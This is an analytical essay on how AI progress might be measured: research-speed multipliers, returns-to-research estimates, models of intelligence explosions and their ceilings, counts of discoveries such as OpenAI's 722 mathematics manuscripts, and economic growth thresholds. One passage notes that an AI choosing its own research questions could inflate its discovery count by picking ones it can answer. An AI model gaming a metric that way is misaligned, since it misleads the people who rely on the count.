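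Once unaided people can make no further progress, the research-speed multiplier becomes infinite for any AI that still can. An AI that needs a decade to find the next improvement gets the same score as one that needs a minute. Similarly, a mathematician who proves a theorem in an afternoon and one who takes forty years are both infinitely fast compared with chimpanzees. So the multiplier can no longer rank systems that outperform every human, though ranking them was one of the main reasons for using it.

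Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they "aren't sure how to handle this conceptually", but suggest reading a very large multiplier as a kind of average. Superintelligent AI might have a multiplier of 1,000 in some fields, a much higher one in others and an infinite one in the rest, which in effect "averages out" to 1,000,000.

They don't say which kind of average they mean, and most kinds don't work. The ordinary average of 1,000 and infinity is infinity. A harmonic mean, which averages the time each field takes instead of its speed, does give a finite answer. Suppose for simplicity that the multiplier is 1,000 in a share $p$ of fields and infinite everywhere else. The harmonic mean is then

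$$\frac{1{,}000}{p}$$

If people could not advance half of the fields, the multiplier would be only 2,000. For it to reach 1,000,000, $p$ would have to be 0.001, meaning that people could not advance 99.9% of fields. A multiplier that large would mostly measure how many fields people cannot advance, and would depend little on how fast the AI works. It would then be a comparison with human ability, much like the percentages it was meant to improve on.

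Infinite values would be rarer if the multiplier is read according to its definition, which counts the amount of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask the reader to reduce different research agendas to a single dimension, so people don't have to make the same discoveries as the AI, only ones that improve efficiency by as much. On this reading, the multiplier becomes infinite only if human research as a whole would stall before reaching the AI's level. But nobody knows where it would stall, so nobody could tell a multiplier of 10,000 from an infinite one.

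The no-AI baseline also becomes harder to estimate over time. METR already has trouble repeating its trial because developers don't want to give up their AI tools, and eventually no researchers will have worked without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's baseline also assumes that the number of human researchers keeps growing along its old trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year. Even if they only doubled each year, a laboratory with 2,000 researchers would have a baseline of about two million after ten years. A multiplier for 2035 would therefore compare actual research with a guess at what a hypothetical workforce of that size would have produced.

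Economic growth and counts of discoveries don't need a no-AI baseline, so they avoid both problems. But they can still stop rising, and so can the speed of AI research.

### When progress keeps speeding up

In the model of AI research that Chan and colleagues use, better software supplies more research labour but leaves harder ideas to find. If AI does all the research, and research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software $A$, then software improves at the proportional rate

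$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

As before, $\lambda$ is the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to research labour, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The constant $c$ sets the initial pace. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as software improves. Researchers usually write this condition as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda / \beta$. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

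Chan and colleagues work through an example with a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01, which gives an $r$ of 1.39. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is their estimate of the present pace. The table compares this example with two others that differ only in having a lower $\lambda$.

| Time taken by | $r$ = 0.61 | $r$ = 1 | $r$ = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
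| Third doubling | 7.7 months | 4.5 months | 2.6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 13 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 39 months | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |
| All nine together | 12.6 years | 3.4 years | 1.4 years |

Even with an $r$ of 0.61, the quality of the software rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The quality of AI software may therefore keep rising while its growth rate falls.

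The multiplier rises in all three cases. AI labour grows with $A$, so the multiplier, measured against a fixed human staff working on the same problems, grows in proportion to $A^{\lambda}$. In the slowest case, by the time software is 1,000 times as good, the multiplier has risen by a factor of about 72, but the growth rate has fallen to a fifteenth of its original value. Unaided people would have slowed even more, to about a thousandth of their original rate. The multiplier could rise without limit while AI research slowed almost to a halt, so a rising multiplier doesn't show that progress is speeding up.

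### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several published estimates and adds his own. The table also includes the value implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

| Kind of progress | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
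|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI milestones (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | 4 | not given |

Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. These estimates include the one for language models and the second one for computer vision. Of the three 90% intervals, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1.

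Chan and colleagues infer from the averages of these estimates that AI research would reach ten times its present pace within about a year and a half of full automation. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which together take 17 months.

The main assumption is that $r$ stays at its present level and that nothing else, such as a shortage of experiment compute or data, slows progress. Chan and colleagues say that $r$ must eventually fall below 1. The historical estimates may be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly and some inventions, such as the Transformer, were worth much more in large models. They may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after pre-training. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which could bias the result in either direction.

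The time to reach a tenfold pace depends on $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, not only on their ratio. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. The economic model behind the equation normally limits $\lambda$ to at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With a $\lambda$ of 1 and the same $r$, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

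Kokotajlo and Lifland's much higher value comes from a disagreement about what counts as progress. Most estimates measure how much less computing power today's algorithms need to match an older AI. Measuring instead how much more computing power the older algorithms would need to match today's AI might give a far larger number. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. Tom Davidson, an economist of AI whose work they discuss, doubles his estimate of $r$ to allow for such gains in ability, which they think is too little. If the older algorithms could never catch up, the ratio of computing power would be infinite, and $r$ would have the same problem as the multiplier.

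### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

These estimates concern what happens after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves research enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and multiply three quantities:

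- the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort, which they put at 1
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, which nobody has measured well
- the rise in the ECI from a given proportional improvement in algorithms, which they put at 6.5

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1, so each ECI point has to raise research effort by more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%. This is roughly the improvement in algorithmic efficiency needed to gain a point.

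Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has added to productivity by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When the older model came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If staff have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey found, each point has added about 9%. If each point had added 15%, they would have become about nine times as productive.

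The estimate of 9% a point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and Kwa's estimate of 2.5 would give only 6% a point. Research also depends on more than labour, so an uplift for staff overstates the gain for research as a whole. The survey covered Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so the uplift and the 16 points are not for quite the same model. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the value of a point seems to be rising, so the most recent points may have been worth more.

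The 15% threshold depends on the assumption that algorithms and research inputs have both been growing threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for improvements across all of AI development. If that figure is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%. Their conclusion that AI research is not yet accelerating by itself is reasonable on their preferred figures, but changing this one uncertain input could reverse it.

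### A model with two conditions

Chan and colleagues' equation treats better software as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

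If efficiency improves and capability doesn't, the tasks that only people can do hold up everything else. With unlimited AI labour, the greatest possible increase in research effort is

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of tasks AI can do and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research effort can rise by a factor of at most 5.9. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370.

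If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Suppose its chips can do twice as much work as its human staff. People and AI together then supply three times the original labour, so research effort can at most triple, even if AI learns to do almost every task.

Efficiency and capability progress each have their own version of $r$, and acceleration therefore requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, because efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. He estimates capability returns of 3.45, using METR's time horizons and an assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks. Under that assumption, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time its time horizon doubles. He attributes just under half of the growth in time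 horizons to software and excludes the rest, which came from more computing power.

Both central estimates meet the condition, but both are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the combinations.

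Efficiency is also where the evidence conflicts most. Growth estimates in Tadepalli's sources range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest, from Gundlach and colleagues, leaves out improvements whose value depends on the size of the AI model. Tadepalli's main assumption about computing power is that research needs it only to run AI workers, so Tadepalli's model can't be used to tell whether experiments would slow progress. It also treats an AI with better research taste than any person as only more efficient at a task people can already do, which leaves out the kind of acceleration that matters most in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

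The three results are compatible because they are answers to different questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate AI's recent contribution, Tadepalli projects current rates of automation forward, and Chan and colleagues assume research that needs no people. Together, the results make an acceleration plausible, but none can establish that $r$ is above 1.

### Infinity in finite time

In Chan and colleagues' equation, an $r$ above 1 means that research accelerates and reaches an infinite pace in a finite time. With an $r$ of 1.39, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. Research would reach ten times today's pace after 17 months and an infinite pace two months later.

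Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, is not sure that anyone in the field expects these measures to reach infinity. Researchers treat the equation that predicts this as a description of part of the path, and expect something it leaves out to take over before the predicted date. They also use "intelligence explosion" in different senses. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances arriving in months or less, so a reader could consistently accept one and reject the other.

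*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, if a quantity $A$ grows at a rate proportional to $A \log A$, its number of digits roughly doubles at regular intervals. It might go from 100 to 10,000, then to 100 million, then to 10 quadrillion. $A$ would eventually far exceed any exponentially growing quantity, but it would still be finite on every date.

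Ord thinks this outcome is much more likely than the usual equations suggest, because AI doesn't improve continuously. A company has to design, train and deploy one system before that system can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and proves that $A$ can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.

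An old example from Ray Solomonoff meets this condition. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster machines. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which computers would be infinitely fast.

If generations can't get shorter than some minimum, infinity is impossible, however large each improvement is. Suppose a system of quality $A$ always produces a successor of quality $A + A^2$, and each generation takes three months. Starting from 1, the qualities are

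$$1,\; 2,\; 6,\; 42,\; 1{,}806,\; 3{,}263{,}442$$

The last of these arrives after 15 months, whereas the corresponding continuous equation would have reached infinity after three. Growth in steps is still very fast, but it stays finite because only a finite number of steps can happen before any date, and each adds a finite amount.

Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can now take three months or more, but the ninth doubling in their example takes about two weeks. To keep up, each new model would have to be several doublings better than the last, or the company would have to improve its existing models without retraining them from scratch. That might work for a while, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero.

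His theorem also shows that we could infer little about intelligence from an infinite result. If each generation is sufficiently shorter than the last, $A$ reaches infinity in finite time even if each generation adds only 1 to it. Ord also points out that several of these models use $A$ to measure efficiency, so they describe a "labour explosion", in which a company gets more and more work from the same chips. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) had already distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence.

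### Ceilings

All these models need a limit somewhere, and modellers have chosen very different ones. GATE, a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, assumes by default that software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it is today, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. An earlier model by Davidson assumes a limit of a trillion times. Both figures are assumptions rather than measurements.

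The choice of ceiling greatly affects the highest pace research could reach. If $r$ stayed at 1.39 up to the ceiling, research would peak at about 36 times its initial pace with a ceiling of 10,000, and about 48,000 times with a ceiling of a trillion. The choice would hardly affect how long the acceleration lasted, because software would get from the lower ceiling to the higher one in about 16 days. Unless better software makes training almost instantaneous, no company could train new models that quickly, so the equation must fail before then.

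A shortage of computing power could impose a lower ceiling. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI capability depends on algorithmic efficiency $A$ and training compute $T$ as follows:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If $T$ is 10, better algorithms raise capability until $A$ is also 10, when capability reaches 100. After that, further algorithmic improvements don't raise capability until the company gets more chips, although the measured efficiency of its algorithms could keep rising.

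Kokotajlo and Lifland try to estimate a ceiling for the multiplier from differences between people. The best researchers in their survey have about three times the research taste of the median at the same company, and the gap shows no sign of narrowing near the top. They infer that the best researcher alive is probably not close to the limit. They guess that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone would have about ten times better taste, and that AI designs could go beyond anything a human brain allows. This is a fair reason to think the limit is above the best living person, but it doesn't show how far above. They call the argument highly speculative, and add that their scenario would be much the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000.

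Economic growth has physical limits even at ordinary rates. Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that growth of 2% a year can't last another 8,200 years. By then the economy would be about $3 \times 10^{70}$ times its present size, and since our galaxy probably has fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. At 30% a year, the rate in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, the economy would reach that size in about 620 years. Such a limit allows very fast growth, but only for a short time.

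Discoveries could run out in the same way. Suppose a field contains 10,000 discoveries, and researchers make 10 in the first year and double that number every year. By the end of the ninth year they have made 5,110. If the doubling continued, they would have the capacity to make 5,120 in the tenth year, which is more than the 4,890 that remain. Anyone measuring the field after nine years would see its rate of discovery still doubling, even though it had less than a year of discoveries left.

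## Rates of scientific discovery as a measure of AI

A discovery rate measures AI by how fast people gain new knowledge with its help. It can be a count, such as theorems proved or drugs approved per year, or a compression claim, which compares how long the same progress takes with and without AI. If progress that takes people $T$ years with AI would have taken them $H$ years without it, the compression is $H/T$. For example, "a century in a decade" is a compression of 10.

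Counting discoveries avoids the need to estimate $H$, the no-AI baseline, but it requires a rule for what makes one discovery. The burst of AI mathematics in autumn 2026 gives very different totals under different rules.

### Fifty years of biology in five

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He had in mind a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

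He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing, gene editing with CRISPR, and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, the rate of such discoveries could rise tenfold, and that most other progress in the field would follow from them.

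As evidence, he notes that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

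Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. His view can't be stated as a single ratio, because a thousand years in ten and a hundred years in one both speed up progress 100-fold. He expects every line of research to have a minimum delay, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. Running many lines in parallel increases total progress without shortening that delay.

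### A growth model for "a century in a decade"

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach the same tenfold compression for technology as a whole, using an equation from growth economics. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, technology improves at the proportional rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

This has the same form as Chan and colleagues' equation for AI software, but here $A$ is the technology of the whole economy, $S$ is total research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set $\lambda$ at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work, and $\beta$ at 2.4 because ideas get harder to find. They measure $A$ by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Their "century of progress" is therefore an amount of productivity growth, and the model does not count individual discoveries.

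Research effort has been growing by about 4% a year. In the model, that gives steady productivity growth of

$$\frac{\lambda \times 4\%}{\beta} = \frac{0.75 \times 4\%}{2.4} = 1.25\%$$

a year. A hundred years at this rate make the economy about 3.5 times as productive, so a century in a decade means productivity growth of about 13% a year for ten years.

To make progress ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5. It then has to keep growing ten times as fast as usual, at 40% a year, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The total increase over the decade is

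$$21.5 \times 1.4^{10} \approx 620$$

Without the initial jump, research effort would have to double about every year, a roughly thousandfold increase over ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after it matches human effort. This is an increase of about ten million times, and in the model it produces more than three centuries of progress.

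So far the model counts only thinking as an input to research. To include laboratories and experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace $S$ with $C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$, where $C$ is thinking and $P$ is everything physical. The exponent 0.7 is roughly labour's share of research spending. If $P$ stays fixed, thinking has to jump by a factor of 80 instead of 21.5, and then grow by 57% a year instead of 40%. The total increase is about 7,000-fold, still far below ten million.

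But this again assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were 0.5, with the same weights, unlimited thinking would multiply research effort by at most 3.3 and the speed of progress by about 2.5. A century of progress in a decade would then require many more experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a version of the model in which extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They admit that the case "no longer seems clear" in this version, although they still think a century in a decade is more likely than not.

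### Falling research productivity

The value of $\beta$ comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who studied whether ideas are getting harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports their estimate that the effective number of researchers in the world grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. Each researcher in 2020 therefore contributed about a twentieth as much progress as one in 1930. Chan and colleagues list computer hardware, agriculture and drug development among the fields that have needed more and more research labour to maintain the same pace of progress.

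The decline over those ninety years happened because the remaining problems were harder, not because researchers became twenty times less able. Problems would get harder for AI too. AI systems in 2035 would probably have to be much better or much more numerous than those in 2027 to make the same number of discoveries, but a chart of discoveries per year would be flat.

Falling productivity also makes compression claims depend heavily on the baseline. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the number of researchers grows by 4% a year in an ordinary century. If the number stayed constant instead, their equation implies that a hundred years would bring only as much progress as 46 ordinary years, and that an ordinary century's progress would take more than 600 years. Someone who used this constant workforce as the no-AI baseline could therefore describe "a century in a decade" as "six centuries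 in a decade".

Researchers' ability enters the model only through $\lambda$, the parameter for duplication among researchers. Economists have argued that about half of the apparent duplication is really a decline in average ability, because the most able people go into research first. Copies of an AI would not get weaker as their number grew, so $\lambda$ might be closer to 1 for them. Research effort would then need to jump initially by a factor closer to 10 than to 21.5.

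### Counting 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model, with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release a few days later. Based on its figures, the number of discoveries is different under each plausible rule for counting them.

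| What counts as a discovery | Number |
|---|---|
| A manuscript | 722 |
| An open problem with a claimed full or partial solution | 372 |
| A problem that OpenAI claims is fully solved | about 234 |
| A result with a complete computer-checked proof | about 156 |
| A solution to a problem on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important | 90 |
| A result of the greatest theoretical interest | at least 3 |

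Most of the spread comes from differences in importance. Discoveries would be easy to count if they were all alike, but Amodei estimates that in biology one discovery a year is worth about as much as all the rest combined. An AI that produced hundreds of minor results could multiply the count without much effect on the field.

The results also depend on one another. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. One of the most striking papers claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two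 other papers from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed, so a mistake in either would remove at least two discoveries from the total.

Calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems attempted. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so 372 is about 9%, whereas an earlier announcement had implied 45%. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published only results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved more than 9%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Some of the questions are so specific that other mathematicians suspect the model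 posed them itself. An AI that chooses its own questions could raise its count by choosing ones it can answer.

A fixed list of questions avoids this problem. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best AI model correctly answered six or seven of the ten research-level questions in a test called First Proof. Such a score is easier to compare between models, but it is a test result rather than an outcome measure, since it doesn't show how fast mathematics is advancing.

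Turning the October release into a yearly rate is harder still. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. At that rate, one copy running continuously would need 46 days to produce 372 results, not counting failed attempts, while 372 copies could produce them in an afternoon. The number of results per day therefore depends mostly on how many problems OpenAI submits and how many copies it runs. The kinds of problems the model can solve at all are a clearer sign of its ability.

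Computing budgets also vary widely between results. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The release's best-known result, about the Riemann zeta function, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and presumably took far more computing. The month before, OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that the company had used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing power. OpenAI denied the allegations. If the figure is even roughly right, the Navier–Stokes result took thousands of times as much computing as an average October result, though a tally would count each as one entry.

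### When a problem counts as solved

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He had relied on a website whose owner, Thomas Bloom, marks a problem "open" if he personally doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published, so none of the ten was a new discovery. The search was still useful to mathematicians, but a count of new proofs would not reflect that.

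A result can also be only partly new. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Anyone counting discoveries has to either count each result or leave it out, even if half the work was someone else's.

Correctness is unusually easy to check in mathematics because mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The computer can confirm that the code proves a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement expresses the problem they care about. When Leech and colleagues wrote their analysis, nobody had confirmed this for OpenAI's October results. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times'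 *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

Even after a proof passes a check, experts can disagree about whether it proves the right statement. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, although they wrote of the 1,147-page written version that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof. A computer can't settle that dispute, because it is about which theorem would deserve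 the credit.

The fastest verification so far was of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and found no errors.

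Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's readable account, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), already runs to 265 pages and still assumes thirteen statements without proving them. The institute that awards the million-dollar prize requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A yearly count could therefore place this discovery in 2026, when computers had checked it, or in 2028 or later, when the institute could recognise it.

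The proof also changed the value of an earlier discovery. In October, OpenAI's result on the zeta function had ruled out exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis in part of the region where they could occur. Leech and colleagues called that result unprecedented if true. Six weeks later, Alpöge's theorem ruled out exceptions everywhere. A tally would count these as two discoveries, even though the later result includes the earlier one.

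At the end of November, much of the October release was still unchecked. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected some errors, possibly serious ones, especially among the more than half without a Lean proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had made his own work easier, but he wasn't sure that anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays his remarks from the Financial Times. It also quotes Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who argues that mathematics has always been about building and understanding structures, not just proving results; by that standard, a proof that nobody understands is at most part of a discovery.

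### The same AI in different fields

Results outside mathematics are rarely as easy to check. This table uses invented times to show how much an AI's score would depend on the field if the AI made thinking 100 times as fast and changed nothing else.

| Project | Thinking | Checking or trials | Total without AI | Total with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a computer-checked proof | 1,000 days | 1 day | 1,001 days | 11 days | 91 |
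| A new drug | 1,000 days | 3,000 days | 4,000 days | 3,010 days | 1.3 |

Although the AI is equally capable in both rows, someone who judged it by theorems would expect it to transform science, while someone who judged it by drugs would hardly notice it.

The table shows the time for a single project, but a company could run more projects at once. If AI let it put 100 drugs into trials instead of one, approvals could eventually rise a hundredfold, given enough laboratories, patients and money. But the trials would still take about eight years, so the number of approved drugs would barely change for most of the first decade.

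Trials don't have a fixed length, however. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a very large study to detect such a small benefit. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the benefit needs a quarter as many patients. A better-designed drug could therefore spend less time in trials. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. But researchers might need decades to show that a drug against ageing works, unless biologists find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

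Chan and colleagues are more cautious, accepting that even AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technology much because of regulation, supply chains for specialised materials, and the time experiments take. They also note that AI learns best where feedback is fast and reliable. In mathematics, a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, while in biology the feedback is slower, noisier or more expensive. A real AI would therefore probably be better at mathematics than at biology, and the gap between its discovery rates in the two fields would reflect differences in both skill and obstacles.

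### Whether better minds need fewer experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments are the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data and simulate some experiments instead of running them. This extends Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument about research taste to the rest of science. For example, if one drug in ten succeeds in trials, and an AI could choose candidates so well that five in ten did, the same number of trials would produce five times as many new drugs.

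AlphaFold is the best evidence that a program can greatly speed up discovery in one field without general intelligence. It does little besides predict molecular structures, but it has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that laboratories working at their current rate would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold did in one. Its predictions don't fully replace experiments, which also show how other molecules attach to a protein, information that matters for drugs. AlphaFold also depended on decades of earlier experiments, because it learned from the structures they had revealed.

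Amodei's history of biology is weaker evidence. The same people may make several major discoveries because they are more skilled, but an early success also brings money, staff and equipment that help with later ones. The 25-year delay with CRISPR is more persuasive because it suggests that an important fact was available and nobody saw its use. But ideas tend to look obvious afterwards, and a list of successes leaves out equally clever people whose experiments failed.

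Einstein developed general relativity largely from mathematics and thought experiments, without first collecting large amounts of new data. Particle physicists today, by contrast, have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. Better thinking seems to replace experiments mainly where the necessary data already exists and people have not made full use of it. If so, how much AI could speed up progress in a field would depend partly on how much unused data the field has.

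## Economic growth rates as a measure of AI

Economic growth is the yearly percentage change in real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything an economy produces for final use. Measuring AI by growth avoids having to decide what counts as one discovery, because prices put drugs, software and haircuts on a common scale. But the way economists use those prices can hide a very large change in what people are able to make.

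### From 10% a year to a doubling every year

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed in 2025 that the real benchmark for AI should be economic growth of 10% a year. Davidson calls growth of about 30% a year "explosive", and Cotra's tenfold acceleration gives the same rate if the world economy starts from 3%. An economy growing at a rate $g$ doubles in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

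years, which puts the proposals on one scale.

| Threshold | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for comparison | 3% | 23 years |
| Nadella's benchmark | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Christiano's test, slower doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth; Cotra's tenfold acceleration from 3% | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano's test, faster doubling | 100% | 1 year |

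Unlike the others, Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software wherever that is profitable. A system could therefore qualify as soon as its developers finished it, before any growth figure had changed, and no growth figure could prove that it qualified. Her threshold also depends on the initial growth rate, since a tenfold acceleration from 2% would be only 20%.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using economic growth to test how gradual an AI takeoff is. According to AI Impacts, he counts AI's rise to overwhelming influence as a "slow takeoff" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Growth of 20% a year for four years before reaching 100% would meet this definition, while a jump straight from 3% to 100% would not.

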